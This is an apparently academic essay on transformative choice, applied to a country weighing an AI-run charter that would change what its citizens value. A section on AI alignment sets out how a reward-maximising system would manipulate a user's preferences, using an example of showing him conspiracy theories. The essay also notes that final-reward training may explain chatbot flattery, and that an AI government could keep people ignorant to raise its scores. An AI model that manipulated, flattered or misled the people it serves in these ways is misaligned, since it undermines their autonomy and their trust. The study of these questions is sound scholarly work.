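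The charter example belongs in the third class, because the country will approve of whichever option it takes. The rule "choose what you will be glad of" therefore permits both options. It permits neither in the fourth class, and it picks out a single option only in the first two, where the two sets of preferences already agree.

Bykvist shows that the country cannot guide its choice by asking only what its actual future citizens will prefer and ignoring those who will never exist. What the actual citizens will prefer depends on what the country chooses, so it would have to predict its own decision before it could tell which option is right. But once it is sure how it will vote, it has nothing left to deliberate about.

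*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) argues that the two sets of preferences can be a poor guide even when they agree. In a case Pettigrew calls Unhappy Parent, a man without children values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120. If he becomes a parent, these values will fall to 12 and 8, and if he doesn't, they will stay the same. He prefers parenthood at every stage, so the case belongs in the first class. Yet he would value his life at only 12 as a parent, whereas without a child he would value it at 120 and feel slight regret. Pettigrew thinks he has no good reason to become a parent. The table doesn't show this because it records only which option people prefer. It would also have to compare how strongly the man values his life before and after the change, and some theorists doubt that such comparisons make sense.

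### Better off, as judged by themselves

Governments already change people's preferences on a small scale through nudges, which present options in a way that steers people towards one without removing the others, as when a cafeteria puts the salad first. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew takes this to mean the judgment people would make after the nudge if they had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational biases.

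In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) apply this test to laws and policies that lead to transformative experiences. They connect it to the liberal tradition, which gives authority to people's own judgements, both out of respect and because people are unusually well placed to know whether a choice has made their lives better. But they find that the test is indeterminate for some life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with the result whichever option they choose.

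In a smaller example from Sunstein's earlier paper, Mary's health insurer automatically enrols her in a cheap plan with limited cover, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the insurer had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have liked that one just as much. Whoever designs the scheme therefore cannot choose between the plans by asking whether Mary would approve.

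The test would still exclude a charter that its own citizens hated, but it would allow any charter that made its citizens love it. Sunstein himself admits to some unease about nudges that work by altering preferences, and he recalls the end of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

One remedy is to require that people approve of the change both before and after it happens. Pettigrew considers this for a man whom the government nudges into adopting a child. The man did not want to adopt, but he will be glad once he has. The original test allows the nudge, which seems wrong, and the stricter test forbids it. The stricter test would also forbid the charter, because the predecessors object.

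However, the stricter test favours whichever preferences come first. Consider a country that has lived under a charter for generations and can now return to self-rule. Its people give self-rule a weight of 0.3 and would refuse. If they returned to it, their grandchildren might give it a weight of 0.7 and be glad. The test now rules out self-rule, although the two ways of life and the two sets of weights are the same as before. A predecessor who relies on the test to reject the charter would have to accept that it also protects a charter already in force.

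### Welfare as a tie-breaker

Paul and Sunstein suggest that welfare might break the tie, by asking which life would be better for people rather than which they would approve of. Sunstein had made the same proposal in *Deciding to Opt* (2023), where he argues that people facing such decisions should aim to improve their lives rather than satisfy their preferences. He recognises that this requires knowing what makes a life better, and he names pleasure, a sense of purpose, and psychological richness, which is a variety of experiences and perspectives that may challenge one's values.

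One life can offer more pleasure and another more purpose. Suppose a life under the charter scores 8 for pleasure and 3 for purpose, and a life under the old order scores 5 and 7. The charter scores higher overall only if pleasure gets more than 4/7 of the total weight, or about 0.57. The predecessors would probably give it less than that and the successors more, so their original disagreement would return as a disagreement about welfare. Paul and Sunstein also acknowledge that such different goods may be incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale on which to compare them.

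If welfare consists of getting what one prefers, the question of whose preferences count arises again. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as getting what one prefers. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Derek Parfit imagines strongly wanting not to be deceived. Under the theory he calls Preference-Hedonism, a deception does him no harm if he never believes it is happening. Under the Success Theory, it harms him anyway because his desire is unfulfilled. The difference would matter for successors who wrongly believed their votes still controlled the AI system.

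Bykvist argues that the usual preference-based view can contradict itself. Suppose a woman can lead life A or life B. If she leads A, she will be indifferent to it (0) and dislike the thought of B (−2). If she leads B, she will like it (6) but like the thought of A more (8). She prefers A in both cases, which suggests that A is better for her. But she would like her life if she led B and be indifferent to it if she led A, which suggests that B is good for her and A is not. Bykvist concludes that one life can be better for a person even though she would always prefer the other.

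Even if theorists agreed about what welfare is, they would still have to decide how far a person should change to get more of it. Hawkins (2019), in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, considers the view that self-interest gives a person most reason to choose the future with the greatest welfare, whatever she wants now. The view seems right for Sharon, a painter with recurring depression who is proud of her illness because she sees it as a mark of her gift. Medication would end both her depression and her wish to paint. She would find other work just as fulfilling, form lasting relationships and consider the change an excellent choice. Hawkins thinks Sharon should take the medication, even though she doesn't want it.

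Chloe's life is going fairly well when a scientist offers to erase her memories, beliefs and values and give her the personality most likely to flourish. The same view implies that she should accept, because her future would contain more welfare. Hawkins shares the common intuition that this cannot be right.

Hawkins doubts the natural reply that the woman who woke up afterwards would not be Chloe, drawing on a thought experiment by Bernard Williams. If captors told you that they would erase your mind and then torture the person who remained, you would have reason to fear the torture, which suggests that you would still be there to suffer it. One could say instead that Chloe survives but loses her self, meaning her character and values. But Sharon may lose hers too, in which case this explanation would rule out a change that seems good.

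On this view, the country should choose whichever system would produce the most welfare, even if it did so by changing its citizens' preferences. A defender of the charter would say that the citizens are like Sharon, attached to a burden they have learned to be proud of, while a critic would say that they are like Chloe. More facts about the two futures would not settle which comparison is better.

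### Creating a desire and then meeting it

The charter appeals to the successors partly because of wants that it produced. Parfit uses another case, quoted in the blog post *Benefitting a Person* (2016), to examine whether satisfying such wants benefits anyone. He tells you that he is about to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will supply enough of the drug for you to satisfy it at once.

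Suppose neither the craving nor the injection brings any pleasure or pain. If satisfying a desire always made a life better, and satisfying a stronger desire made it better still, the drug would provide a large benefit every day. But hardly anyone would think the drug had improved their life. So satisfying a desire cannot be enough to make a person better off, at least when someone created the desire in order to satisfy it.

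The charter example contains a similar gain. The charter provides the same self-rule and comfort under either set of weights, and its total rises from 4.1 to 6.9 only because what people want has changed. If the drug is no benefit, those extra 2.8 points are a weak reason to adopt the charter.

A successor could answer that the old order gains in the same way. It would score 5.2 with her weights but scores 6.8 with those of her predecessors, who may care so much about self-rule because they grew up with it. If the country discounts the new order's gain, it must also discount this gain of 1.6 points, and it then has no weights left to compare the two orders with.

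Parenthood is also a reason not to dismiss all created desires. A father's wish to be with his daughter did not exist before she did, and he satisfies it every day. Few people would deny that satisfying it does him more good than the drug does.

One way to tell them apart is Bykvist's distinction between preferring something to its absence and having a positive attitude towards it. He prefers not having a headache to having one, but he feels neutral about not having one, and he would gain nothing by acquiring more preferences like this and satisfying them. The addict may merely prefer having his injection to going without it, while the father delights in his daughter. The successors could resemble either. If the charter had made them anxious about the slightest inconvenience and then spared them from it, their comfort would be much like the injection.

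But suppose the drug in Parfit's example were improved, so that the addict welcomed each injection and was glad, looking at his life as a whole, to be an addict. His attitude would be as positive as the father's. Bykvist says his theory does not deal with the creation and satisfaction of new desires, and it offers no obvious reason to refuse the improved drug. Anyone who still refuses it must think that some things are not worth wanting, however gladly people want them. A predecessor might count comfort without self-rule among these things, though a successor would not.

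## Rules for weighing earlier and later preferences

A country that cannot agree on which wants are worth having might still agree on a rule for how much the preferences of predecessors and successors each count, and use it to decide. Philosophers have worked out several such rules for a single person whose preferences change. Applying them to a country is an inference, although Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) mentions that whole societies face a similar problem in thinking about how to shape humanity's far future.

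### Counting only one set of preferences

The simplest rule counts only what the chooser prefers at the time of choosing. The predecessors score staying at 6.8 and the charter at 4.1, so under this rule they refuse the charter. This is ordinary decision theory, but it can go wrong when the results come much later. OUPblog gives the example of a man who loves Disney World and can buy a year's pass that becomes valid when he turns 80. The pass is worth a high price by his present tastes, but he expects to have little interest in the rides at that age.

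One defence of the rule is that a sensible buyer already wants his 80-year-old self to have a good time, and this present preference gives him a reason to keep his money. The defence works only for people who have such a preference. Under this rule, a predecessor who did not care whether the successors got what they wanted would have no reason to take them into account.

In *What Will Be Best for Me?*, Baumann (2018) goes to the other extreme. He considers Simone, who is deciding whether to have a child and expects to be glad of whichever choice she makes. He argues that her present preferences are irrelevant because she is asking the question on behalf of her future self. This may be right for someone who only wants to know which life will suit her. It is less convincing for a predecessor who thinks adults ought to govern themselves, since he isn't trying to predict what will suit anyone.

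Suppose the country counts only final preferences, the ones people have once the change is complete. If an option only needs approval under those preferences, both options pass, so the country has to compare totals to choose between them. The charter scores 6.9 with the successors' weights, and staying scores 6.8 with the weights people would still have if they stayed, so the charter narrowly wins.

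The man on OUPblog also considers making a will he cannot change, leaving everything to an effective health charity. He has watched many people move from the political left to the right as they aged, and he expects to do the same. But he abhors those future views and sees no reason to give them full weight in a decision he makes now.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives a case that is harder to dismiss as a political disagreement. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove this risk. But once she has a child, she will probably love it so much that she would rather have had that child than any other. So if she conceives now, she can expect to be glad she did, but hardly anyone would think this a good reason not to wait.

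### Scoring each moment by the preferences held then

Another rule scores each year by the preferences people have in that year, then adds up the scores. This has some appeal, because the people who live through a year are the ones who judge it. Staying scores 6.8 every year. The charter scores 4.1 in each year before people's weights change and 6.9 in each year afterwards. Compared with staying, it loses 2.7 points in each early year and gains 0.1 in each later one, so it needs 27 later years to make up for one early year. If everyone's weights changed after ten years, the charter would need another 270 years to catch up.

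The rule ranks a fast change of values above a slow one, whatever the method. A system that converted the population in one year instead of ten would cut the initial loss from 27 points to 2.7. The rule also gives no weight to what people want for years they will not score themselves. A predecessor may care more about whether his grandchildren govern themselves than about anything in his own life, but only his grandchildren will score those years.

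### Requiring both sets to accept

The stricter test for nudges, which requires both earlier and later preferences to accept an option, rules out the charter. Whether keeping the old order passes depends on whose later preferences count. People who grew up under the old order would accept it, but the people the charter would have shaped would not. If the preferences of this second group count, the test forbids both options, even though the country has to take one of them. If only the preferences of people who will actually exist count, keeping the old order passes, and the test still favours whichever preferences come first.

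A veto also gives no weight to how strongly anyone holds a preference. If the predecessors only slightly preferred staying and the successors would be far more satisfied under the charter, the predecessors' preference would still prevail. To avoid this, a rule has to measure how strong the preferences are and weigh them against each other.

### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew's character Aneri faces almost the same choice as the country. She can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer for her local council. She now values conformity slightly more than self-direction. The conservation job leaves some room for self-direction and would suit her as she is. Police work leaves very little, but it would probably lead her to value conformity more, and would then suit her very slightly better than the conservation job suits her now.

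Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. As he explains in Open for Debate, his present self currently has the power to decide for this collective but will step down and pass the power on. A decision should therefore reflect the values of all the selves it affects. If an option can lead to the states s₁, s₂ and so on, its value is

V(option) = P(s₁) × A(s₁) + P(s₂) × A(s₂) + …

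where A(s), the aggregate utility of a state, is a weighted average of the utilities that the different selves assign to it:

A(s) = w₁u₁(s) + w₂u₂(s) + …, with weights that add up to 1

Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, takes the probabilities from the present self alone and averages only the utilities. *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]*, a draft about AI systems that accept correction, quotes the book's condition that the average covers a person's utilities "within that state". If Aneri takes the conservation job, the police officer she might have become never exists, so that officer's opinion of conservation work doesn't count.

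Suppose the charter is certain to change people's weights and staying is certain to preserve them. If the country stays, everyone who exists scores the result at 6.8, so the average is 6.8 however the country distributes the weights. If it adopts the charter, let the predecessors have weight a and the successors 1 − a. The charter then scores

4.1a + 6.9(1 − a) = 6.9 − 2.8a

This is more than 6.8 only if a is below 1/28, or about 0.04, so the successors would need more than 96 percent of the weight. This matches the ratio of 27 years to one in the previous calculation, because adding up years weights each set of preferences by how long it lasts.

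The restriction to selves within a state makes a large difference. If the successors' score of 5.2 for staying also counted, staying would come to 6.8a + 5.2(1 − a), and the charter would win whenever a was below about 0.39. Pettigrew's version seems more reasonable, since it is odd to count how people would judge a world in which they never exist. But it also means that whose preferences count depends on which option is chosen.

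The probabilities matter too. Suppose there is only an even chance that the charter would change people's weights. If it didn't, everyone would score it at 4.1, so its value is

0.5 × (6.9 − 2.8a) + 0.5 × 4.1 = 5.5 − 1.4a

which is below 6.8 for every possible a. The charter does better the more reliably it changes people, and anyone designing a charter to pass this test would have an incentive to make the change certain.

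Critics object that the answer can depend on how finely the chooser divides up the possibilities. Pettigrew replies that each state should specify everything that any of the selves cares about. In this example, "the country adopts the charter" would be too coarse, because it leaves open whether people's values change and therefore whose utilities to average.

The rule still needs weights. Pettigrew thinks the present self owes something to the others, much as a citizen owes something to other citizens. Future selves must have some weight because the decision affects them, and past selves must have some if they made sacrifices from which the present self benefits. The present self may give its own values a bit more weight. These duties leave a wide range of permissible weights. (What a country owes to people who are not yet born may be different from what a person owes to her later self.)

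One might narrow the range by giving a future self less weight the more its values differ from one's present values. This would deal with the man's will, but OUPblog calls it parochial. Someone who followed this rule would never choose anything he expected to change his values greatly, even if he thought the new values perfectly reasonable.

A project summary from the University of Bristol compares Pettigrew's averaging to combining climate scientists' judgements about future sea level. The comparison is imperfect. Climate scientists are all estimating the same quantity, so averaging can cancel out their errors, but there may be no true weight for self-rule between 0.7 and 0.3. The country therefore has to defend an average of the predecessors' and successors' scores as a fair compromise rather than an accurate estimate.

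In the charter example, any country that gives its own people more than about 4 percent of the weight should stay as it is, so the choice of weights seems to matter little. This result assumes that a point on the successors' scale means the same as a point on the predecessors' scale.

### Comparing strengths of preference

Utility scales resemble temperature scales in having no natural unit or zero. Someone's utilities represent her preferences just as well if one multiplies them all by the same positive number, or adds the same number to each. So suppose one stretches the successors' scale by half. They now score the charter at 10.35 and staying at 7.8. They still prefer the charter, and they would make all the same choices as before, including choices between gambles. But the charter's aggregate utility is now

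4.1a + 10.35(1 − a) = 10.35 − 6.25a

and it beats staying whenever a is below about 0.57. The predecessors could have more than half of the weight and still lose. Moving the zero point matters as well. If one adds 1 to every score the successors give, the charter comes to 7.9 − 3.8a and wins when a is below about 0.29.

The weighted sum therefore depends on a comparison between the two groups that their choices do not reveal. With equal weights, the charter wins if the successors' score is above 9.5 on the predecessors' scale, which requires stretching their own score by about 38 percent. Whoever applies the rule has to know whether the successors care about their way of life that much more than their own scores indicate.

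A common method, the zero-one rule, gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, and treats equal numbers as equal strengths of preference. Baumann objects that the result depends on the range of options a person considers. Suppose a person's satisfaction is 0.78, and she then learns of an option better than any she had considered. The new option now has a utility of 1, and her satisfaction falls to, say, 0.58. It would be strange to conclude that learning of a new possibility had made her worse off, and forgetting the best option would not make her better off. Baumann compares this to ranking athletes. Someone who comes second in the high jump is not a better athlete than someone who comes third in a marathon just because second is ahead of third.

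This dependence is a more serious problem in a handover, because an AI government that followed the zero-one rule could raise its own score by keeping people ignorant. Suppose both groups' ranges run from 0 to 10, so that the rule turns the successors' 6.9 into 0.69. If growing up under the charter leaves them unable to imagine anything better, the charter becomes the best option in their range and scores 1. It then beats staying, at 0.68, whenever the predecessors' weight is below about 0.54, even though the successors live exactly as before and have only lost the idea of an alternative.

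Baumann concludes that no one can meaningfully compare the satisfaction of two possible future selves when both would be satisfied, and that in such cases there is often no better or best option. Bykvist is less sceptical and thinks a person can choose the life in which she would be more satisfied overall. Baumann argues that comparing happiness instead of preferences does not help, because people may differ in how happy they can be, in how finely they distinguish degrees of happiness, and in what they think a good life is. Many would have called Ludwig Wittgenstein's life unhappy, but he is said to have described it as wonderful at the end.

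The argument about ranges is convincing against the zero-one rule but less convincing against every comparison. Baumann asks how a new best option could make a person worse off, and the question is persuasive because we think we can tell that she is no worse off than before. That judgement already compares her satisfaction before and after her range of options changes. If we can make it, some comparisons must be possible without the zero-one rule.

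Pettigrew considers several other ways of matching the scales. One uses fixed points, which are outcomes that have the same value for both selves. Suppose predecessors and successors both score the worst life they can imagine at 0. The predecessors give close friendship a 6 and the successors give it a 4, but the successors grieve as long for a lost friend and give up as much to keep one as the predecessors do. One might conclude that friendship matters equally to both and that the successors just use smaller numbers. Each successor point is then worth 1.5 predecessor points, which is the factor that turned 6.9 into 10.35.

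However, this works only if friendship is a fixed point. If life under the charter made people care less about their friends, the 4 would be accurate and the scale would need no stretching. Grief and sacrifice are only rough evidence about this. Baumann allows that rough comparisons may be possible, for example between someone whose most important preferences have failed and someone whose most important preferences have succeeded. Baumann would be miserable in the Foreign Legion and fine in civilian life, so he can choose between them. Rough evidence might also show that the successors do not care ten times as much as the predecessors. It is much less likely to show whether they care 30 or 40 percent more, which the country needs to know if it weighs both groups equally.

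### An AI that can change the preferences it serves

An AI system that serves people faces a version of the same problem if it can influence what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem by modifying the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. In the standard model, the system takes an action in its current state, moves to a new state with a certain probability and receives a reward. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. One fixed reward function determines all the rewards.

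Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state the person might be in. A cognitive state, written θ, includes anything that affects how she evaluates what the system does, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The model gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

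The action aₜ can therefore change the person as well as the world. The person may assign different rewards to the same action in different cognitive states. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The charter example is ambiguous in this sense.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either do nothing or show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. As he is, he never wants to see them. As a conspiracy theorist, he would always want to. The rewards per step are:

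| | The system does nothing | The system shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of rewards, with each reward evaluated according to Bob's cognitive state at the time. Over two steps, doing nothing gives a total reward of 20, while showing him conspiracy theories gives −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, doing nothing gives 30, while showing him conspiracy theories gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore change his preferences by showing him conspiracy theories, even though its only objective is to satisfy him.

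Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose a system can permanently change a person's reward function, and would then earn a higher long-run average reward per step than it could without the change. If it plans far enough ahead, every policy that maximises the sum of momentary rewards will make the change. The charter example meets this condition, because 6.9 is more than 6.8. If people's weights changed after one year, a system would do better to leave them alone if it planned for fewer than 28 years, and to change them if it planned for longer.

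Planning less far ahead is not a reliable remedy. A recommender system that optimizes only for the next click will offer misleading headlines, even though these eventually make users distrust it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight definitions of alignment with a person whose preferences can change.

| Definition | What scores the system's actions | Weaknesses, according to Carroll and colleagues |
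|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's reward function at each step | Often rewards changing people |
| Final reward | Her reward function at the end | Ignores any objection she had before the change |
| Initial reward | Her reward function at the start | Can lock in early preferences, and can make her unhappy for their sake |
| Natural shifts reward | The reward functions she would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on that development, and can still reward influence |
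| Constrained real-time reward | Her current reward function, provided that her preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | Her current reward function, one step ahead | Can still reward influence, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designers consider correct | Requires designers to decide which one is correct |
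| ParetoUD | Every reward function she could have, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

The first three correspond to rules that a country might use, which count the preferences people have at each moment, those they have at the end, or those they have at the start. ParetoUD resembles the requirement that both sets of preferences accept the choice. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, and "Pareto" means that the system must choose, from among the acceptable policies, one that it could not improve under one reward function without making it worse under another. In Bob's case only inaction qualifies, because Bob, with his current preferences, objects to anything else.

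A system that maximizes Bob's initial reward gains nothing by giving him new preferences, but it can lock in the ones he already has. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. Serving a person's initial preferences may even cause him to lose them. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he led it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep encouraging him, even though each step loses him 10 points by his new reward function.

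Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight definitions either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They also use an example to explain why a cleverer formula might not help. Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired she doesn't want to be nudged, but once energised she is glad of the nudges and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her case has the same numbers as Bob's, yet many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. No rule that uses only the numbers can do both.

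Pettigrew's weighted sum is not among the eight definitions, but one can apply it to these cases. If Bob's original self has weight a, showing him conspiracy theories at every step scores −100a + 100(1 − a) = 100 − 200a per step. Doing nothing scores 10, because the conspiracy theorist never exists. The system therefore converts Bob if a is below 0.45. It nudges Diana under the same condition, so using a single weight for both cases gives the wrong result in one of them. Pettigrew could use a different weight for each, but he would need a reason beyond the scores, such as the view that conspiracy theories distort a person's judgement and exercise does not.

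The examples are deliberately simple, so they show that a definition can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues did not test the definitions on people. They assume that the system knows every reward function and how its actions would change them, and they argue that this strengthens their case because the difficulty remains even with full knowledge. They link some of the definitions to current practice, though only under simplifying assumptions. Training recommender systems by reinforcement learning resembles using real-time reward. Training chatbots to give the kinds of answers that people rated highly afterwards resembles using final reward, which may help to explain why chatbots flatter.

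Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could be adapted to a collective by letting the changing reward functions stand for a society's changing preferences, but they do not carry this out. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of what is best for someone who changes. This comparison is less reassuring for a handover to AI, because a friend who helps someone badly usually has no power over everyone else.

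### Proposals from 2026

Two papers from 2026 propose ways for AI to serve people whose values change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the work of Carroll and colleagues but do not look for a single correct objective. They let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

- It should not create lasting conflict between her immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values.
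- At the end of the period, she should endorse how things went.
- It should not move her preferences too far or too quickly from where they would otherwise have gone.
- It should not increase her factual errors about matters that affect her preferences.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Only some of these limits would restrain the charter. It satisfies the second because the successors endorse it, but applying that limit alone amounts to counting final preferences. The fourth would exclude a charter that tricked people into believing that their votes still controlled the system. An honest charter would mainly have to pass the third. Kanwal and Tran define this limit by the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under some baseline. They set one bound on the distance at any moment and another on its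 sum over time. If self-rule would have kept its weight of 0.7 without the charter, a bound of 0.2 at any moment would keep the weight at 0.5 or above, and people would still prefer staying. A bound of 0.3 would let the weight fall to 0.4, at which point they would prefer the charter.

The result therefore depends on the size of the bound and on the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran leave both open. They suggest that the right baseline may be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. If AI governed a whole country, there might be no unaffected group from which to estimate the baseline. They also acknowledge that a baseline without intervention can protect preferences that ought to change, such as those that sustain discrimination or addiction. Their paper presents a mathematical sketch and reports no test of it.

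Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, worry less about AI changing people than about AI holding them back. Citing both Paul and Pettigrew against freezing preferences, they model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant has a model M of its user's values V, which it updates at a rate λ:

M(t + 1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

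At each step, the user's values, V, change in response to random exploration, her neighbours, her assistant and experience. The assistant pulls them towards its model of her, M, by α(M − V). Experience pulls them by w(E − V) towards E, the values that would serve her best in current conditions. Since M reflects her past, a persuasive assistant keeps her values close to what they used to be.

If one leaves out neighbours and random changes and lets E move steadily by v per step, the equations imply that her values eventually trail behind E by

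(v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, she trails by 0.1 if the assistant has no influence. If its influence is α = 0.2, she trails by 0.3 when it learns slowly (λ = 0.1) and by 0.14 when it learns faster (λ = 0.5). Assistants that adapt too slowly can therefore lock in outdated values, and Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment should adapt over time. Their model also allows what they call trust traps. People use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so a user and her assistant can keep trusting each other while both lose touch with the world around them.

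Tomašev and colleagues support these conclusions with mathematical analysis and simulations, which they regard as a first step toward richer simulations. They also cite experiments in which AI influenced real people. In one, brief conversations with an AI reduced participants' belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is the reverse of what happened to Bob, and it shows that AI can influence people in welcome ways. The experiment did not test whether adaptive assistants would prevent value lock-in.

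The model is also biased when applied to a handover, because it assumes that people would do best to have the values that suit current conditions, though Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claim about which values are right. Under the charter, the AI government would largely determine those conditions. With comfort plentiful and self-rule scarce, a weight of 0.3 for self-rule might suit those conditions better than 0.7, and the model would classify a citizen who still wanted to govern herself as slow to adapt.

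## Choosing for discovery, commitment or aspiration

The rules for weighing preferences score the charter by what people want now, what they would want later, or some mixture of the two. Several philosophers think a person facing a transformative choice can choose for other reasons. She might be curious about the new life, see it as following from who she already is, commit herself to it, or hope to learn to value it. These proposals concern individuals, so applying them to a country is an inference.

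### Choosing in order to find out

A person cannot know in advance what parenthood will be worth to her, so Paul proposes that she decide by how much she wants to find out. McQueen, in *Choosing to be changed*, quotes Paul's advice about having a child: "you choose it in order to discover who you'll become". The person choosing can assign a value to that discovery, which lets her use decision theory again. Likewise, to turn down the new life rationally, she must prefer not to discover how it would change her.

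This seems wrong about many people who refuse. A predecessor who believes adults ought to govern themselves may be very curious about life under the charter and still vote against it. Paul's proposal allows for this, because it covers only people who want to decide by what the outcomes would be like to live through. Others can decide for different reasons. For example, a queen can rationally have a child because the throne needs an heir, whatever she expects motherhood to feel like.

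Bykvist accepts that curiosity is reason enough to try a durian if the fruit is safe and nothing else is at stake. But he thinks it would usually sound "frivolous and self-absorbed" to say one joined a war or had a child to see what it was like. He also doubts that people value discovery apart from what they discover. Someone who wonders how durian tastes cares about the taste, and few people care how it feels to know it. In *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, Bykvist and Stefánsson conclude that Paul's solution fails for texture fetishists, the only people who, in their view, really have her problem. A plausible reason is that such a person learns nothing about the value of fatherhood from being told that he can find out how it feels by becoming a father.

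Discovery also doesn't help someone choose between two unfamiliar lives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. *Uncomfortable Decisions* (Bloom and Paul, 2022) describes someone who could become either a dentist or a pianist. As a dentist she might rate her happiness at 4, and as a pianist at only 2, but as a pianist she would insist that a life devoted to music is far more satisfying. In either career she would have discovered something and would be glad she had not chosen the other. A country choosing between two rival charters would be in the same position.

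When only one charter is on offer, staying beats it by 11w − 5 points for a citizen who gives self-rule a weight of w. For a predecessor, whose weight is 0.7, the gap is 2.7 points. For discovery to change his vote, finding out what the charter is like would have to be worth about two-thirds as much to him as everything else it offers. If discovery is worth 0.2 points, it changes the vote only of people whose weight for self-rule lies between about 0.455 and 0.473. McQueen would give discovery roughly this role, as a tie-breaker for someone whose values leave her torn.

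Moreover, only people who had lived under both systems would make the discovery. Their grandchildren would have grown up with the charter, so self-rule would be unknown to them. If curiosity is a good reason to adopt the charter, it is just as good a reason to abandon it two generations later.

Curiosity justifies risks to oneself more readily than risks to others. Suppose a woman moves to a town run by an AI system to find out what living there is like. She bears most of the risk, and the philosopher Akhlaghi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would say that others have a duty not to interfere. But if she votes for the charter for the same reason, she imposes a risk on everyone in the country.

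McQueen discusses a similar objection by the philosopher Shupe, about parents deciding whether their deaf child should have a cochlear implant. The parents' curiosity hardly matters, because the child will live with the result. Shupe thinks the objection mostly doesn't apply to choices such as becoming a parent or changing career, since they mainly affect the chooser. McQueen disagrees, because these choices also affect partners and children. A mother who had a child just to find out what it was like would have trouble giving the child that reason later. Similarly, a successor could be glad to live under the charter and still be appalled to learn that her grandparents had adopted it out of curiosity.

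### Acting on who one already is

McQueen's alternative is to reason from one's practical identity, meaning the values, roles and commitments one endorses on reflection. Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is deciding whether to work in a hospital in war-torn Syria. She can't imagine what it would be like or predict how it would change her. But she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and valuing something involves seeing reasons to act on it. Someone who values friendship will miss a football match to sit with a friend whose mother has died, without first needing to compare how the two evenings would feel. In the same way, Julia has a reason to go to Syria.

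McQueen offers this as an addition to Paul's solution. Someone who wants to become a soldier purely to experience battle can still base her choice only on curiosity. But McQueen thinks curiosity should carry little weight in most large decisions.

One objection is that Syria may change the values Julia relies on. McQueen replies that someone who cares about acting with integrity wants her decision to express the values she has now, and need not worry about later changes she cannot predict or control. This reply does not fit the charter well, because the predecessors can predict the change. Someone who holds self-rule as an ideal has more reason to refuse when she can foresee the change.

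Practical identity could still support a handover. Suppose the country has always promised to care for its old and sick, and no human government can now keep that promise. Its citizens might accept the charter as Julia accepts hardship, because a commitment they already endorse requires it. If they had no such commitment, or could keep it without the charter, the predecessors' identity would give them reason to refuse. The successors' identity would likewise give them reason to keep the charter.

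This way of reasoning can also protect bad arrangements. Aristocrats who are asked to accept elections might say that ruling is part of who they are. McQueen's answer is that a person should often be able to give reasons acceptable to those whom the choice affects, and the peasants would be unlikely to accept this one. The requirement is less useful for the charter, because people brought up under either the old order or the charter would accept the reason for choosing it, whether that was "we thought adults should govern themselves" or "we wanted you to be safe".

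### Preferences about preferences

When people endorse their values on reflection, they express a higher-order preference. A predecessor, for example, wants to govern himself and also wants to go on wanting this. We can ask why his endorsement should count. If he answers that he endorses being the kind of person who endorses self-rule, the same question arises about that preference. The chain of answers must go on forever, circle back, or stop at a preference he can't support with another.

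Ullmann-Margalit, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that people choose their most basic standards of morality and rationality "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons". The encyclopedia explains that who we are is the framework for our other choices, so we have no framework for choosing who to be.

Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, raises a related doubt about the general policies by which people govern themselves, such as "be consistent" or "always do what's best for me". She asks why a person's actual policies should have authority over her if brainwashing could have put them there. The same doubt applies to both sides in the charter case, since each group's values were partly shaped by the order it grew up under.

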